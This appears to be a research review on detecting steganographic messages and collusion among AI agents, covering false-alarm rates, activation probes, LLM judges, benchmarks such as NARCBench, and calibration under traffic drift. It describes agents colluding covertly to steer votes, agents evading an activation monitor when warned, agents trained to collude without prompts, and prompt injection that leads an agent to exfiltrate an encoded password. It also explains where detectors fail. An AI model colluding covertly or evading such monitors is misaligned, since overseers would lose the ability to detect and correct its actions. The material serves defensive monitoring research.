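In *A study on the false positive rate of Stegdetect*, Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013) ran a later version of Stegdetect on 40,303 images from Google. It flagged 6.8% of them for JPHide at the default sensitivity, 0.3% at the lowest setting they tried and 58% at the highest. They treated these as false-alarm rates by assuming that the images were clean, though they acknowledged that some might contain watermarks. Using these rates to measure prevalence would be circular, because the formula requires the false-alarm rate α to find the prevalence π, and here α comes from assuming that π is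 zero.

Recall is uncertain too, because testers measure it on encodings they know about. If a detector with 90% recall in the laboratory caught only 30% of the hidden messages in real traffic, the formula would give about a third of the true rate. For encodings that leave the distribution of texts unchanged, recall (β) equals the false-alarm rate (α), so the number of alarms can't be used to estimate how common such messages are.

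The formula works much better when the false-alarm rate α is close to the base rate. With α at 0.001% and recall still at 90%, a 20% error in α would shift the platform's estimate by only about 22 messages a day. But the operator would first have to establish that α was that low.

### Estimating the rate by random review

The alternative is for people to read a random sample of messages without using the detector. This takes little work when the thing they are counting is common. For example, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

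Low rates are harder to measure. If the true rate is π, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages are all clean is (1 − π)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−π*n*). This falls to 5% when π*n* is about 3. If reviewers read *n* messages and find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

Reviewers on the example platform can read 500 messages a day. If all 500 are clean, the rate of hidden messages is probably below 0.6%, which still allows for 60,000 a day. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 messages and finding them all clean, which would take all of the reviewers' time for 600 days and leave nobody to look at alarms. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, they would find three hidden messages on average in that time. Three finds would be compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000, a fourteenfold range.

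This assumes that reviewers recognise the hidden messages they read, which is far from certain. If they recognised only one in ten, the same 300,000 clean reviews would support a bound of only 1 in 10,000. The bound also applies only to the period the sample came from. Eleven months of clean samples are little help in estimating the rate in the twelfth if one agent discovers a trick that month and hundreds of others copy it.

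Reviewing a random sample of alarms is much faster. At the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000, about 0.09% of the platform's alarms are true. If reviewers read about 3,300 randomly chosen alarms, which would take a week, and found no hidden messages, the operator could conclude that the share of true alarms was probably no higher than 0.09%. Provos and Honeyman did much the same, with password guessing in place of human reviewers. Like their search, this method can count only the kinds of hidden message that the detector catches. To learn about the others, someone has to read messages that raised no alarm.

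### How much a wrong guess matters

The estimated base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so the table shows precision across the whole range for two false-alarm rates, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Hidden messages a day | Base rate | Precision if α is 1% | Precision if α is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0009% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.009% | 8.3% |
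| 100 (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 98.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator can tell that nearly all alarms are false without knowing the base rate. Even if hidden messages were a hundred times more common than assumed, more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, an alarm could be almost certainly true or almost certainly false, depending on the base rate, which nobody has measured. But the operator would get only about 100 false alarms a day, so staff could check every alarm unless hidden messages were several times more common than assumed. If staff could tell the true alarms from the false ones, the operator would soon have a direct measurement of precision, and could use it to estimate how often agents send the kinds of hidden message that the detector can catch.

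## How much do current detectors catch when false alarms must be rare?

The example platform screens 500,000 conversations a day and can review 500 alarms, so it can handle a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per conversation. The useful measure of a detector is therefore how many hidden messages it catches at that rate. Researchers have measured this for a few activation probes, though mostly on collusion that agents arranged in private rather than on hidden text. Almost no such measurements exist for detectors that read text.

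### Detectors that read text

Most text detectors are classifiers trained to tell ordinary texts from similar ones that researchers have produced with hidden messages. A simple classifier counts words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that appear in most texts. A more elaborate one is a small language model trained further on the same examples. A detector can also check whether words and short phrases appear as often as a model of ordinary text would predict. The design in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* also uses the record around the text, such as timing and tool calls.

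Text detectors work because a code makes an agent choose words for reasons other than their meaning. The code that uses "finished" or "completed" and "soon" or "shortly" is an example. If agents normally write "completed" and "soon" 90% of the time each, but coded messages use both words in each pair equally often, a detector that flags every message containing "finished" will catch 50% of coded messages and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. If it flags only messages with both of the rarer words, and the two choices are independent, it will catch 25% of coded messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding a third pair of synonyms like these would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and make each alarm much stronger evidence, but the detector would catch only 12.5% of coded messages.

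An agent can do better still with a code whose words appear about as often as they do in ordinary text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* uses a standard result to show how this limits any detector. Let ε be the relative entropy between clean messages and messages with hidden content. It measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Then

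β ≤ α + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most five percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, recall is therefore at most 5.1%. A tighter limit of about 0.8% follows directly from the fact that reducing a text to "alarm" or "no alarm" cannot increase the relative entropy. On the example platform, a detector of single messages used against such a code would catch, on average, less than one of the day's 100 hidden messages and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

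The same paper proposes measuring recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, which is the right test. But its author labels the numbers in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, so the proposed detector has no measured performance yet.

Very few studies of hidden text report recall at a strict false-alarm rate or use traffic in which hidden messages are rare. Dimgba and Williams chose a threshold to limit false alarms, and at that threshold their detector seldom triggered a rewrite. An operator who has only the text therefore has little reason to expect high recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

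### Probes tested on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks, to test whether activation probes can detect collusion. They trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medical ethics, hiring and insurance. In each scenario, four agents discuss two options and then vote. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should get a liver transplant. In the collusive version, two agents have instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because the hospital's largest donor wants this, and not to mention the donor. They agree on tactics in a private channel and then argue their case over three public rounds. In the clean version, all four agents have honest instructions.

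Rose and colleagues record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages. A logistic regression finds the direction in these numbers that best separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They then compare five ways of scoring the whole group. The simplest takes the highest individual score. Another, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the individual scores.

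They applied the probes without retraining to six other kinds of task and to the blackjack game. In one of the six, an agent submits code with a deliberate security flaw, and a second agent writes a thorough-looking review that never mentions the flaw. Only the blackjack game involves hidden text. In it, the card counter and its partner play alongside two honest agents.

On blackjack, the best method had an AUROC of 1.00 on three of the four models tested and 0.99 on the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. Claude models reading the transcripts did much worse, and could not tell collusive games from clean ones unless they had seen examples of the kind of code in use. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committee discussions instead, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

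These AUROC figures are for whichever method scored best. On GPT-OSS-20B that was Activation Alignment, and the other four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.77. On the six other kinds of task, Activation Alignment was the worst method for the other three models. An operator has to choose a method before knowing what the agents will do, so they can't count on getting the best figure.

Detection was also weaker on those six tasks. The best method's average AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 across models. Rose and colleagues also report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% for Llama-3.1-70B. It was 100% on blackjack but only 38% on the other tasks, even with the best method. Rose and colleagues conclude that a single check is not enough for this kind of collusion. The blackjack result comes from only 20 clean games, too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that wrongly flagged 10%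 of clean games would have about a one in eight chance of flagging none of the 20.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, recalculated the results for the six tasks from the NARCBench team's released data. They pooled the tasks, so a single threshold had to work for all of them, as it would for an operator with mixed traffic. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 but caught only 17% to 23% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both these figures and the 38% are imprecise because there were at most 36 clean runs. With so few, a rate of 1% means no false alarms, so the threshold depends on whichever clean run scores highest.

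### A larger test with stricter thresholds

To measure recall properly, Mohsin and Rahman ran a much larger experiment using the same 50 committee scenarios. Groups of three to eight agents, all running the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, discussed the options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the runs, one or more agents received an instruction during the discussion to steer the group towards the worse option without being noticed. If two or more agents received it, they also got a private channel. In 412 of these 1,000 runs, every agent given the instruction voted for the worse option.

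The 1,900 clean runs include 700 ordinary discussions and 1,200 that resemble collusion in some way, such as 300 in which agents receive the same instruction to collude but refuse.

The detectors score each run after the last round of discussion and before the vote. This timing matters because, after the vote, a rule that flags any run with a vote for the worse option has an AUROC of 0.99 for successful collusion. The same rule catches nothing before the vote, since there are no votes to check. NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote, which may be one reason for its near-perfect results on them.

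The table shows recall before the vote, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | Activations | 0.99 | 86% | 70% |
| Decision probe | Activations | 0.91 | 45% | 24% |
| NARCBench probe | Activations | 0.76 | 7% | not reported |
| Judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | Text | 0.67 | 25% | not reported |
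| Judge (Qwen3-14B) | Text | 0.67 | 10% | not reported |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.68 | 20% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned language model | Text | 0.72 | 18% | not reported |

The researchers trained the best probe to separate colluders from agents in every kind of clean run, including agents that refused to collude. They trained the decision probe mainly on agents that had all received the same instruction and were free to join in or refuse, with some choosing each. For the figures at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, they enlarged the clean set to 3,894 runs, which allows about four false alarms.

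AUROC predicts these recall figures poorly. The NARCBench probe has a higher AUROC than any text detector but the lowest recall. The two judges have the same AUROC, yet one catches two and a half times as many attempts as the other.

Each judge is a language model that reads the public discussion and answers whether each agent is secretly coordinating with others. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Both judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, which means much of their apparent skill came from seeing the outcome. Both are small by current standards, and Mohsin and Rahman did not try the largest commercial models, which might do better.

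In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote, so even a perfect reader would have little evidence of collusion. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on what the public discussion reveals. It can't be a limit on text detectors in general, because all four in the table did better, presumably by picking up clues in the wording. The best probe caught 77% of the attempts in which nobody had argued for the worse option in public.

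The main result also held on a second task, in which agents review a proposed change to a program and colluders try to get a flawed one approved. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 87% of attempts and the decision probe caught 49%.

### What the best probe detects

Mohsin and Rahman found that the probe mainly detects the instruction to collude rather than a decision to do so, which makes its recall of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% less impressive.

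Their most direct test compares colluders with agents who refused. Both groups had received the same instruction, but the refusers' context also contained a note that they had decided not to take part. The probe separated the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers then deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages, and reran the model on the same public messages. With only those messages to distinguish the groups, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had apparently relied more on the instruction and the absence of the note than on anything the colluders did.

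In repeat tests, the AUROC after the deletion was somewhat higher, at 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with the larger model Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The researchers had decided in advance that only a fall to 0.75 or below would count as a full replication, and only code review met this standard. The instruction therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of what the probe detects. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the deletion gives the probe inputs unlike any it was trained on. The decision probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.73, so the deletion doesn't remove every trace of the decision.

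Two other tests support the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the worse option, compared with 90% of runs in which they acted on the instruction. When agents were free to choose whether to join in, those who refused still scored well above normal, though lower than those who joined.

Earlier detectors have the same weakness. A probe trained by NARCBench's method did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations drift from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. In the original tests of both detectors, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a detector could score well just by recognising the instruction.

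This casts some doubt on the blackjack result too, since only the cheating agents had instructions to cheat. Rose and colleagues checked for some confounds by training a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, which it could not do. But none of those agents had been told to collude, so the check can't show whether the main probe was detecting that instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested refusers on committee votes and code review but not on blackjack. Nobody has yet shown that a probe detects the signalling itself.

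Detecting an instruction can still be useful when the operator didn't write it, such as when an attacker plants one in a web page that an agent reads. An agent might also pick up a goal during training. To imitate this, Mohsin and Rahman trained agents on colluders' replies with the instruction removed. In a pilot, these agents voted for the worse option 96% of the time without any prompt telling them to. The best probe separated them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold from the main experiment, it flagged every run containing agents trained on colluders' replies, but also 21% of runs with agents trained on honest replies and 28% of runs with unmodified agents. The decision probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the runs with agents trained on colluders' replies. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the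 probes may have reacted to some other trace of the colluders' replies.

More data may not improve the decision probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its recall rose from 19% to 45% only after the researchers added more kinds of clean example, in changes they call exploratory. Adding more agents that had chosen to collude made little difference. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that no monitor can yet reliably tell an agent that acts on an instruction to collude from one that has only received it.

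There is less evidence on agents that collude without being asked to. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on pairs of agents that had to check each other's work but, because of a bug, could not exchange enough information to do so. Some approved the work anyway. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. It is unclear whether the agents were colluding or just showing poor judgement. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their best probe to published runs from the same environment, its AUROC was 0.50. A word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents in those runs colluded openly. None of these results includes recall at a strict false-alarm rate, and the AUROCs give little reason to expect it to be high.

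### What these figures would mean on the example platform

If the best probe performed as well on the platform's conversations as it did on committee discussions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 500 of the 499,995 clean conversations each day. With a recall of 70%, it would also flag three or four of the five conversations with hidden content. Staff could check almost all of these alarms, but only about 0.7% of them would be true. In the experiment, which had 1,000 attempts and 3,894 clean runs, more than 99% of alarms at the same threshold were true.

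The decision probe would raise the same number of false alarms and catch about one of the five conversations, for a precision of 0.24%.

The best probe's ratio of recall to false-alarm rate is 700, but it would have to be roughly 100,000 for half the alarms to be true. If its recall stayed at 70%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about seven in a million, which is far too low to measure with a few thousand clean runs.

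Even the estimate of three or four true alarms a day is optimistic. The 0.1% false-alarm rate was estimated from only about four false alarms, and a threshold chosen on one task gives a different false-alarm rate on another. The operator would also need access to every agent's activations.

Agents might also try to evade the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Much of this loss came from a general drop in scores, which a new threshold could partly correct. Agents trained against the probe might evade it more successfully.

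The largest uncertainty is whether the figures apply to hidden messages. In the committee experiment, colluders planned in plain language in a channel the detector had no access to, whereas the platform's agents conceal content in messages the detector can read, perhaps without any instruction that a probe would recognise. Of these tasks, only blackjack resembles the platform's situation, and its 20 clean games are far too few to estimate performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

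An operator with access only to the text would do worse. If the better of the two judges performed as it did on committee discussions, then at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch about one of the five conversations a day and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

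## How can a very low false-alarm rate be measured and kept?

The false-alarm rate on the example platform has to be around 1 in 100,000 for about half the alarms to be true. An operator can always lower the rate by raising the threshold. Measuring the rate is harder, because a detector this good produces few false alarms to count, and keeping it that low when the traffic changes is harder still.

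### How many clean items does it take?

The 3/*n* rule that gives an upper limit for the base rate also works for false alarms. If a detector raises no alarm on *n* independent clean items, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean items with no alarms, or about 474,000 with one alarm.

A detector that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 300,000 items. For a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

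Estimating the rate takes a larger sample than putting an upper limit on it. If a test produces *k* false alarms on average, the count typically varies by √*k*, a relative error of 1/√*k*. A typical error of 20% therefore requires an average of 25 false alarms, which means testing a detector with a rate of 1 in 100,000 on 2.5 million clean items. The estimate would then be within 20% of the true rate about two times in three, and raising that to 95% would take about 9.6 million items. Butora and Bas, in *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, give a looser rule of thumb for images, which amounts to ten expected false alarms and a typical error of about 32%.

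| False-alarm rate | Clean items needed with no alarm (95% confidence) | Clean items for a typical error of 20% | Time for the example platform to produce the larger sample, in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,500 | 7 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25,000 | 72 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250,000 | 12 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 5 days |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 25 million | 50 days |

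By this standard, even the best measurement of an activation probe's false-alarm rate is rough. The 0.1% rate in Mohsin and Rahman is based on about four false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%. On the example platform, that would mean between 140 and 1,300 false alarms a day.

The platform has plenty of traffic for a larger test, but the operator would have to know that the items were independent and clean.

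### Messages from one template are not independent

Many agents' messages come from a prompt template, a fixed text into which software inserts details such as an order number. If a template leads an agent to write an odd phrase that sets off the detector, it will probably do so every time.

Suppose an operator tests 300,000 clean messages, 1,000 from each of 300 templates, and gets no alarms, but one in every thousand templates on the platform sets off an alarm with every message. The actual false-alarm rate is then 0.1%, or about 10,000 false alarms a day, yet a sample of 300 templates has a 74% chance of including none of the ones that cause them. When all the messages from a template pass or fail together, 300,000 messages amount to only 300 tests. They support an upper limit of 1% on the false-alarm rate, rather than the 0.001% that 300,000 independent tests would support.

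In most cases the dependence is weaker. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per template and ρ is the correlation between alarms within a template. With 1,000 messages per template and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so 300,000 messages provide about as much information as 27,000 independent ones. Adding templates therefore helps more than adding messages from the same templates. Mohsin and Rahman's clean runs have the same limitation because they all reuse the same 50 scenarios.

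### When the clean sample contains hidden messages

A sample of live traffic may include hidden messages that nobody has noticed. On the example platform, a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about 190 alarms a day, 90 of them true. An operator who assumed the traffic was clean would estimate a false-alarm rate of 1.9 in 100,000, nearly twice the real figure.

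Choosing a threshold from such a sample can do more damage. Suppose a day's 10 million messages include 100 hidden ones, and a detector scores all 100 above every clean message. The operator wants a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which would allow ten alarms if every message were clean, and so sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The detector then catches only ten of the hidden messages, a recall of 10%, when a lower threshold would have caught all 100 without a false alarm.

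Reviewers can reduce this risk by checking only the highest-scoring items, since these determine the threshold. However, they may not recognise a hidden message. The operator could also generate traffic in a controlled environment, using agents that have no secret to pass on. That makes contamination less likely, but the messages may differ from live ones.

### One false alarm in a million images

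Researchers who look for hidden messages in images faced these problems first. In *Towards dependable steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker (2015) aimed for one false alarm in a million. They took their images from a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs that Yahoo had released. Their test set had 4.06 million clean photographs and about 407,000 with hidden messages.

Detectors are usually trained to make as few errors as possible, counting false alarms and missed messages equally. Pevný and Ker instead tried to minimise the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches half the hidden messages. In training, they penalised the detector when a clean photograph scored close to or above the average for photographs with hidden messages, and the penalty grew steeply with the score. Their final detector combined 300 simple classifiers, each using 100 randomly chosen measurements of the image.

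A comparable detector with conventional thresholds missed 0.13% of the hidden messages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean photographs. The new detector missed 51% of the hidden messages but wrongly flagged only about 1 in 18,000 clean photographs. At the example platform's base rate, switching to the new detector would raise precision from 0.1% to 8%.

The false-alarm rate was still about 55 times the target, and the hidden messages were unusually large. Pevný and Ker called the hiding method "lousy". The test produced about 226 false alarms, enough to estimate a rate of 1 in 18,000 quite well. But a detector that met the target would have raised only about four, so even 4 million photographs would barely have been enough to measure its rate. The photographs were also not fully independent, because 43,026 users contributed an average of 94 each.

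Testers need to measure false alarms on clean items that played no part in training. The false-alarm rates of Pevný and Ker's simpler classifiers ranged from about 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 9,000 on the training photographs, but from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000 on new ones.

This approach does not depend on images. An operator could train a text detector with the same kind of penalty and test it on millions of messages, if the operator had enough messages it could trust to be free of hidden content.

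### Calculating the rate instead of counting

Counting false alarms becomes impractical for rates much lower than one in a million. Levecque, Klein and colleagues note in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that estimating a rate of one in a billion would take more than 10 billion images. They calculate the rate from a statistical model of clean images instead.

A JPEG file stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as 64 whole numbers. When software converts these back into pixels, it gets fractions and rounds them. At JPEG's highest quality setting, the rounding errors in clean images follow nearly the same distribution whatever the picture shows, and hiding a message changes it.

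The detector runs a separate test for each of the 64 pixel positions. Each test gives the probability that a clean image would depart from the expected distribution at least as much as the tested image does. The detector raises an alarm only if at least one of these probabilities is α/64 or less, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 64 × α/64 = α, even if the tests are not independent.

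The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on a million artificial images but exceeded it on 70,000 real ones, probably because neighbouring pixels in smooth areas such as a clear sky are too alike for the model to be valid. Levecque and colleagues fixed this by ignoring smooth blocks and replacing the theoretical distribution with one measured on about 100 clean images. The rate then stayed within the limit, as far as they could check. However, the detector could not classify 3% of the images, and at low false-alarm rates it caught far fewer hidden messages than a detector without such a guarantee.

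Butora and Bas kept more of the recall by modelling the detector's scores. They found that a neural network's scores on clean images followed a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. This gives a threshold for any false-alarm rate:

*t* = μ + *z*σ,

where *z* is about 3.7 for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 4.3 for 1 in 100,000. On 40,000 test images, the actual rate closely matched the prescribed one down to about 1 in 10,000, the lowest they could check. A second network, which they trained on images of many sizes, gave more extreme scores than a bell curve predicts, and its actual rates drifted from the prescribed ones below 1%.

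Such errors matter most at very low rates. Suppose the scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. A threshold calculated from the Gaussian to give a false-alarm rate of 1% would actually give 1.45%. But a threshold calculated to give 1 in 100,000 would give 44 in 100,000, or about 4,400 false alarms a day on the example platform instead of 100.

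An operator could fit a curve to a text detector's scores in the same way, with the same risk. Text has no obvious counterpart to the rounding errors, because clean messages do not all go through one fixed calculation. The closest is the step in which a language model picks its next word. Whoever runs the model can see how probable each word was and calculate how unusual the choices are. This could expose a program that changed words after the model chose them, but it would probably miss an agent that decided to use a code, because that decision changes the probabilities.

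### A test with no false alarms

Some alterations to an image leave traces that no clean image could contain. *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) uses the fact that JPEG compression cannot produce every possible block of 64 numbers. Changing a few of the numbers to hide a message may create a block that no pixels could have produced. If a solver proves that a block is impossible, someone must have altered it after compression.

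Changing one number in a block made the block provably impossible about 3% of the time, and changing three did so about 15% of the time. A message that changed one number in each of 100 blocks would therefore produce at least one such block about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

However, each proof took at least ten hours. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 1,024 blocks, so checking all of them could take over a year on the same machine. Levecque and colleagues therefore had to simulate the method's performance. The test also requires the exact compression method and works only at the highest quality setting. A quicker version stops checking a block after a time limit and treats it as suspicious. About 0.5% of unaltered blocks also hit the limit, so this version cannot guarantee zero false alarms. Even a proof shows only that someone altered the file, possibly with an ordinary edit.

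A similar check for text would be to rerun the model with the same input and random seed, the number that determines its random choices. If this produced a different message, something else might have written or changed the original. The two runs would need matching software and hardware, because tiny numerical differences can change which word comes next. The check would not detect a code that the agent itself chose, because the model did write those words.

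### Conformal calibration

An operator who has neither a proof nor a reliable model of clean scores can use conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by ranking:

1. Collect *m* clean items that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (1 − α)(*m* + 1), round it up to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.
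4. Raise an alarm on any new item that scores higher.

With 999 clean items and a false-alarm rate of 1%, *k* is 990, so nine of the clean items score above the threshold. A new clean item that resembles the others is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance. This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

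The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample can have a higher rate. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 clean items. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance of exceeding 3 in 100,000. Using the highest of 300,000 clean scores reduces the chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000 to 5%, in line with the 3/*n* rule.

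The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of clean traffic. A threshold could meet the target overall but flag 1% of the messages from a small customer whose agents write in an unusual style. Giving that customer its own threshold would solve this but require a separate calibration sample. The guarantee doesn't cover recall either, because a detector that gave every item a random score would still meet it.

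The most fragile part is the assumption that new clean items resemble those in the calibration sample.

### When the traffic changes

Mohsin and Rahman used conformal calibration for an alarm that could go off in any of the four rounds of a committee discussion. They wrote each instruction in five ways and always tested the probe on an unseen wording. With the usual calibration, honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected on new wordings, and the promised false-alarm rate no longer held.

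Calibrating on a wording the probe had not seen in training solved this, because the new wording shifted the calibration scores in the same way. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%, and at the 1% setting the alarm caught 86% of attempts. This works only if future wordings are about as unfamiliar to the probe as the one used for calibration.

A change of task also raised the false-alarm rate above its target. Mohsin and Rahman set a probe's threshold for 1% false alarms on one task, then applied the probe and threshold to another. Moving between committee votes and code review gave 2.5% false alarms in one direction and 4.0% in the other. The probe still ranked runs almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966, so the problem would not have been visible from the AUROC alone.

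The errors would probably be proportionally larger at stricter thresholds. If scores for clean messages follow a bell curve and a new task shifts the whole curve upwards, a shift that raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.5% would also raise a 0.1% rate to about 0.3%, and one that raises 1% to 4% would raise 0.1% to about 0.6%. The example platform's staff would then face about 1,600 or 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 500. If the threshold were set for a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same shifts would multiply false alarms by about five and eleven.

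Scores can also shift downwards, as they did when Mohsin and Rahman warned agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it. Recall fell, but false alarms also fell almost to zero, so an operator who watched only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

Image researchers call this kind of problem cover-source mismatch. A detector that works on images from one camera or program can fail on images from another. Provos and Honeyman found this when they moved Stegdetect from one camera's photographs to images from eBay.

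In *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms of the Reverse JPEG Compatibility*, Butora, Bas and Cogranne (2023) tested a simple detector based on rounding errors. On images from one compression program, it caught every hidden message at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. On clean images from other sources, false alarms generally rose sharply. One compression method rounds numbers towards zero, which makes clean images look almost as if they contained hidden messages. A neural network trained on images from the first program did even worse, probably because it had learned that program's quirks.

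Butora and colleagues then turned to 301,000 Flickr photographs from unknown programs. Nobody knew whether the photographs were clean, so the researchers labelled them all as clean. Retuning the simple detector on these photographs kept very low false-alarm rates under control, but the detector lost almost all its recall. A neural network trained on about half of them reached about 90% recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. It performed similarly on other sources, except for images whose numbers had been rounded towards zero.

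For agents, the "source" includes the model, the system prompt, the tools, the task and the language. Training on varied traffic should make a detector less sensitive to any one of these, but the operator still has to check the threshold on the traffic the detector will screen.

### Recalibrating after an update

After a prompt update, the operator may only need to reset the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman point out that this takes clean traffic but no examples of collusion, provided the detector still ranks items well. A probe depends on patterns in one model's activations, so when the model is replaced, the operator has to retrain the probe on clean examples and examples with hidden content before setting a threshold. A business that rents a model can face a similar problem with a text detector if the provider changes the model without notice.

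Ideally, the operator recalibrates before releasing the update. It can run the updated agents on stored tasks, using each template about as often as it occurs in live traffic, and set the threshold from the resulting message scores. It can then confirm the false-alarm rate on a second clean sample. The operator should also plant some hidden messages to check recall, which can't be measured on clean traffic.

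After release, the daily number of alarms gives a rough check on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1% per conversation, the platform would have about 500 false alarms a day, and chance alone would usually move the total by no more than about 45. A jump to 1,600 would be obvious on the first day. But either a change in clean traffic or a sudden increase in hidden messages could cause the jump, and resetting the threshold automatically would conceal an increase in hidden messages.

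Suppose an update leads agents to hide content in 5,000 conversations a day. A detector with a recall of 70% would raise about 4,000 alarms, of which 3,500 would be correct. If the operator assumed the alarms were false and raised the threshold until only 500 remained, the detector would catch at most 10% of the 5,000 conversations. Someone should read a sample of the new alarms before changing the threshold.

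Low rates also take time to re-establish after a change. The platform would need five days to collect the 2.5 million conversations required to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 within about 20%. If the operator changed a prompt every week and calibrated only on live traffic, it would know the rate that precisely for two days out of seven. For a rate of 0.1%, the same precision takes 25,000 conversations, or a little over an hour.

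## What sets off false alarms, and can a reviewer recognise one?

After calibration, an operator knows roughly how many false alarms to expect, but someone still has to review the flagged messages. Several kinds of innocent message are likely to be flagged, and telling them apart from messages with hidden content is harder than it sounds.

### Harmless encodings

Agents send each other a lot of text that isn't plain language. They encode files in base64, quote software version identifiers and attach hashes, which are short strings computed from a file so that the receiver can check its copy.

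In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmless work with encodings sets off an activation probe. They built the probe to detect a related threat, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document that leads the agent reading it to encode a password and send it out. They set the threshold so that 98.5% of 500 ordinary responses scored below it. The probe raised no false alarms on another 1,489 ordinary responses.

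The researchers then tested the probe on 46 harmless tasks that involve encoding, such as explaining base64. The false-alarm rate was 0% on the model Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and 100% on Phi-3.5. Yet on Phi-3.5 the probe had an AUROC of 1.00 at recognising kinds of encoding it had not seen in training. It separated encoding from other work perfectly but could not distinguish covert encoding from harmless encoding.

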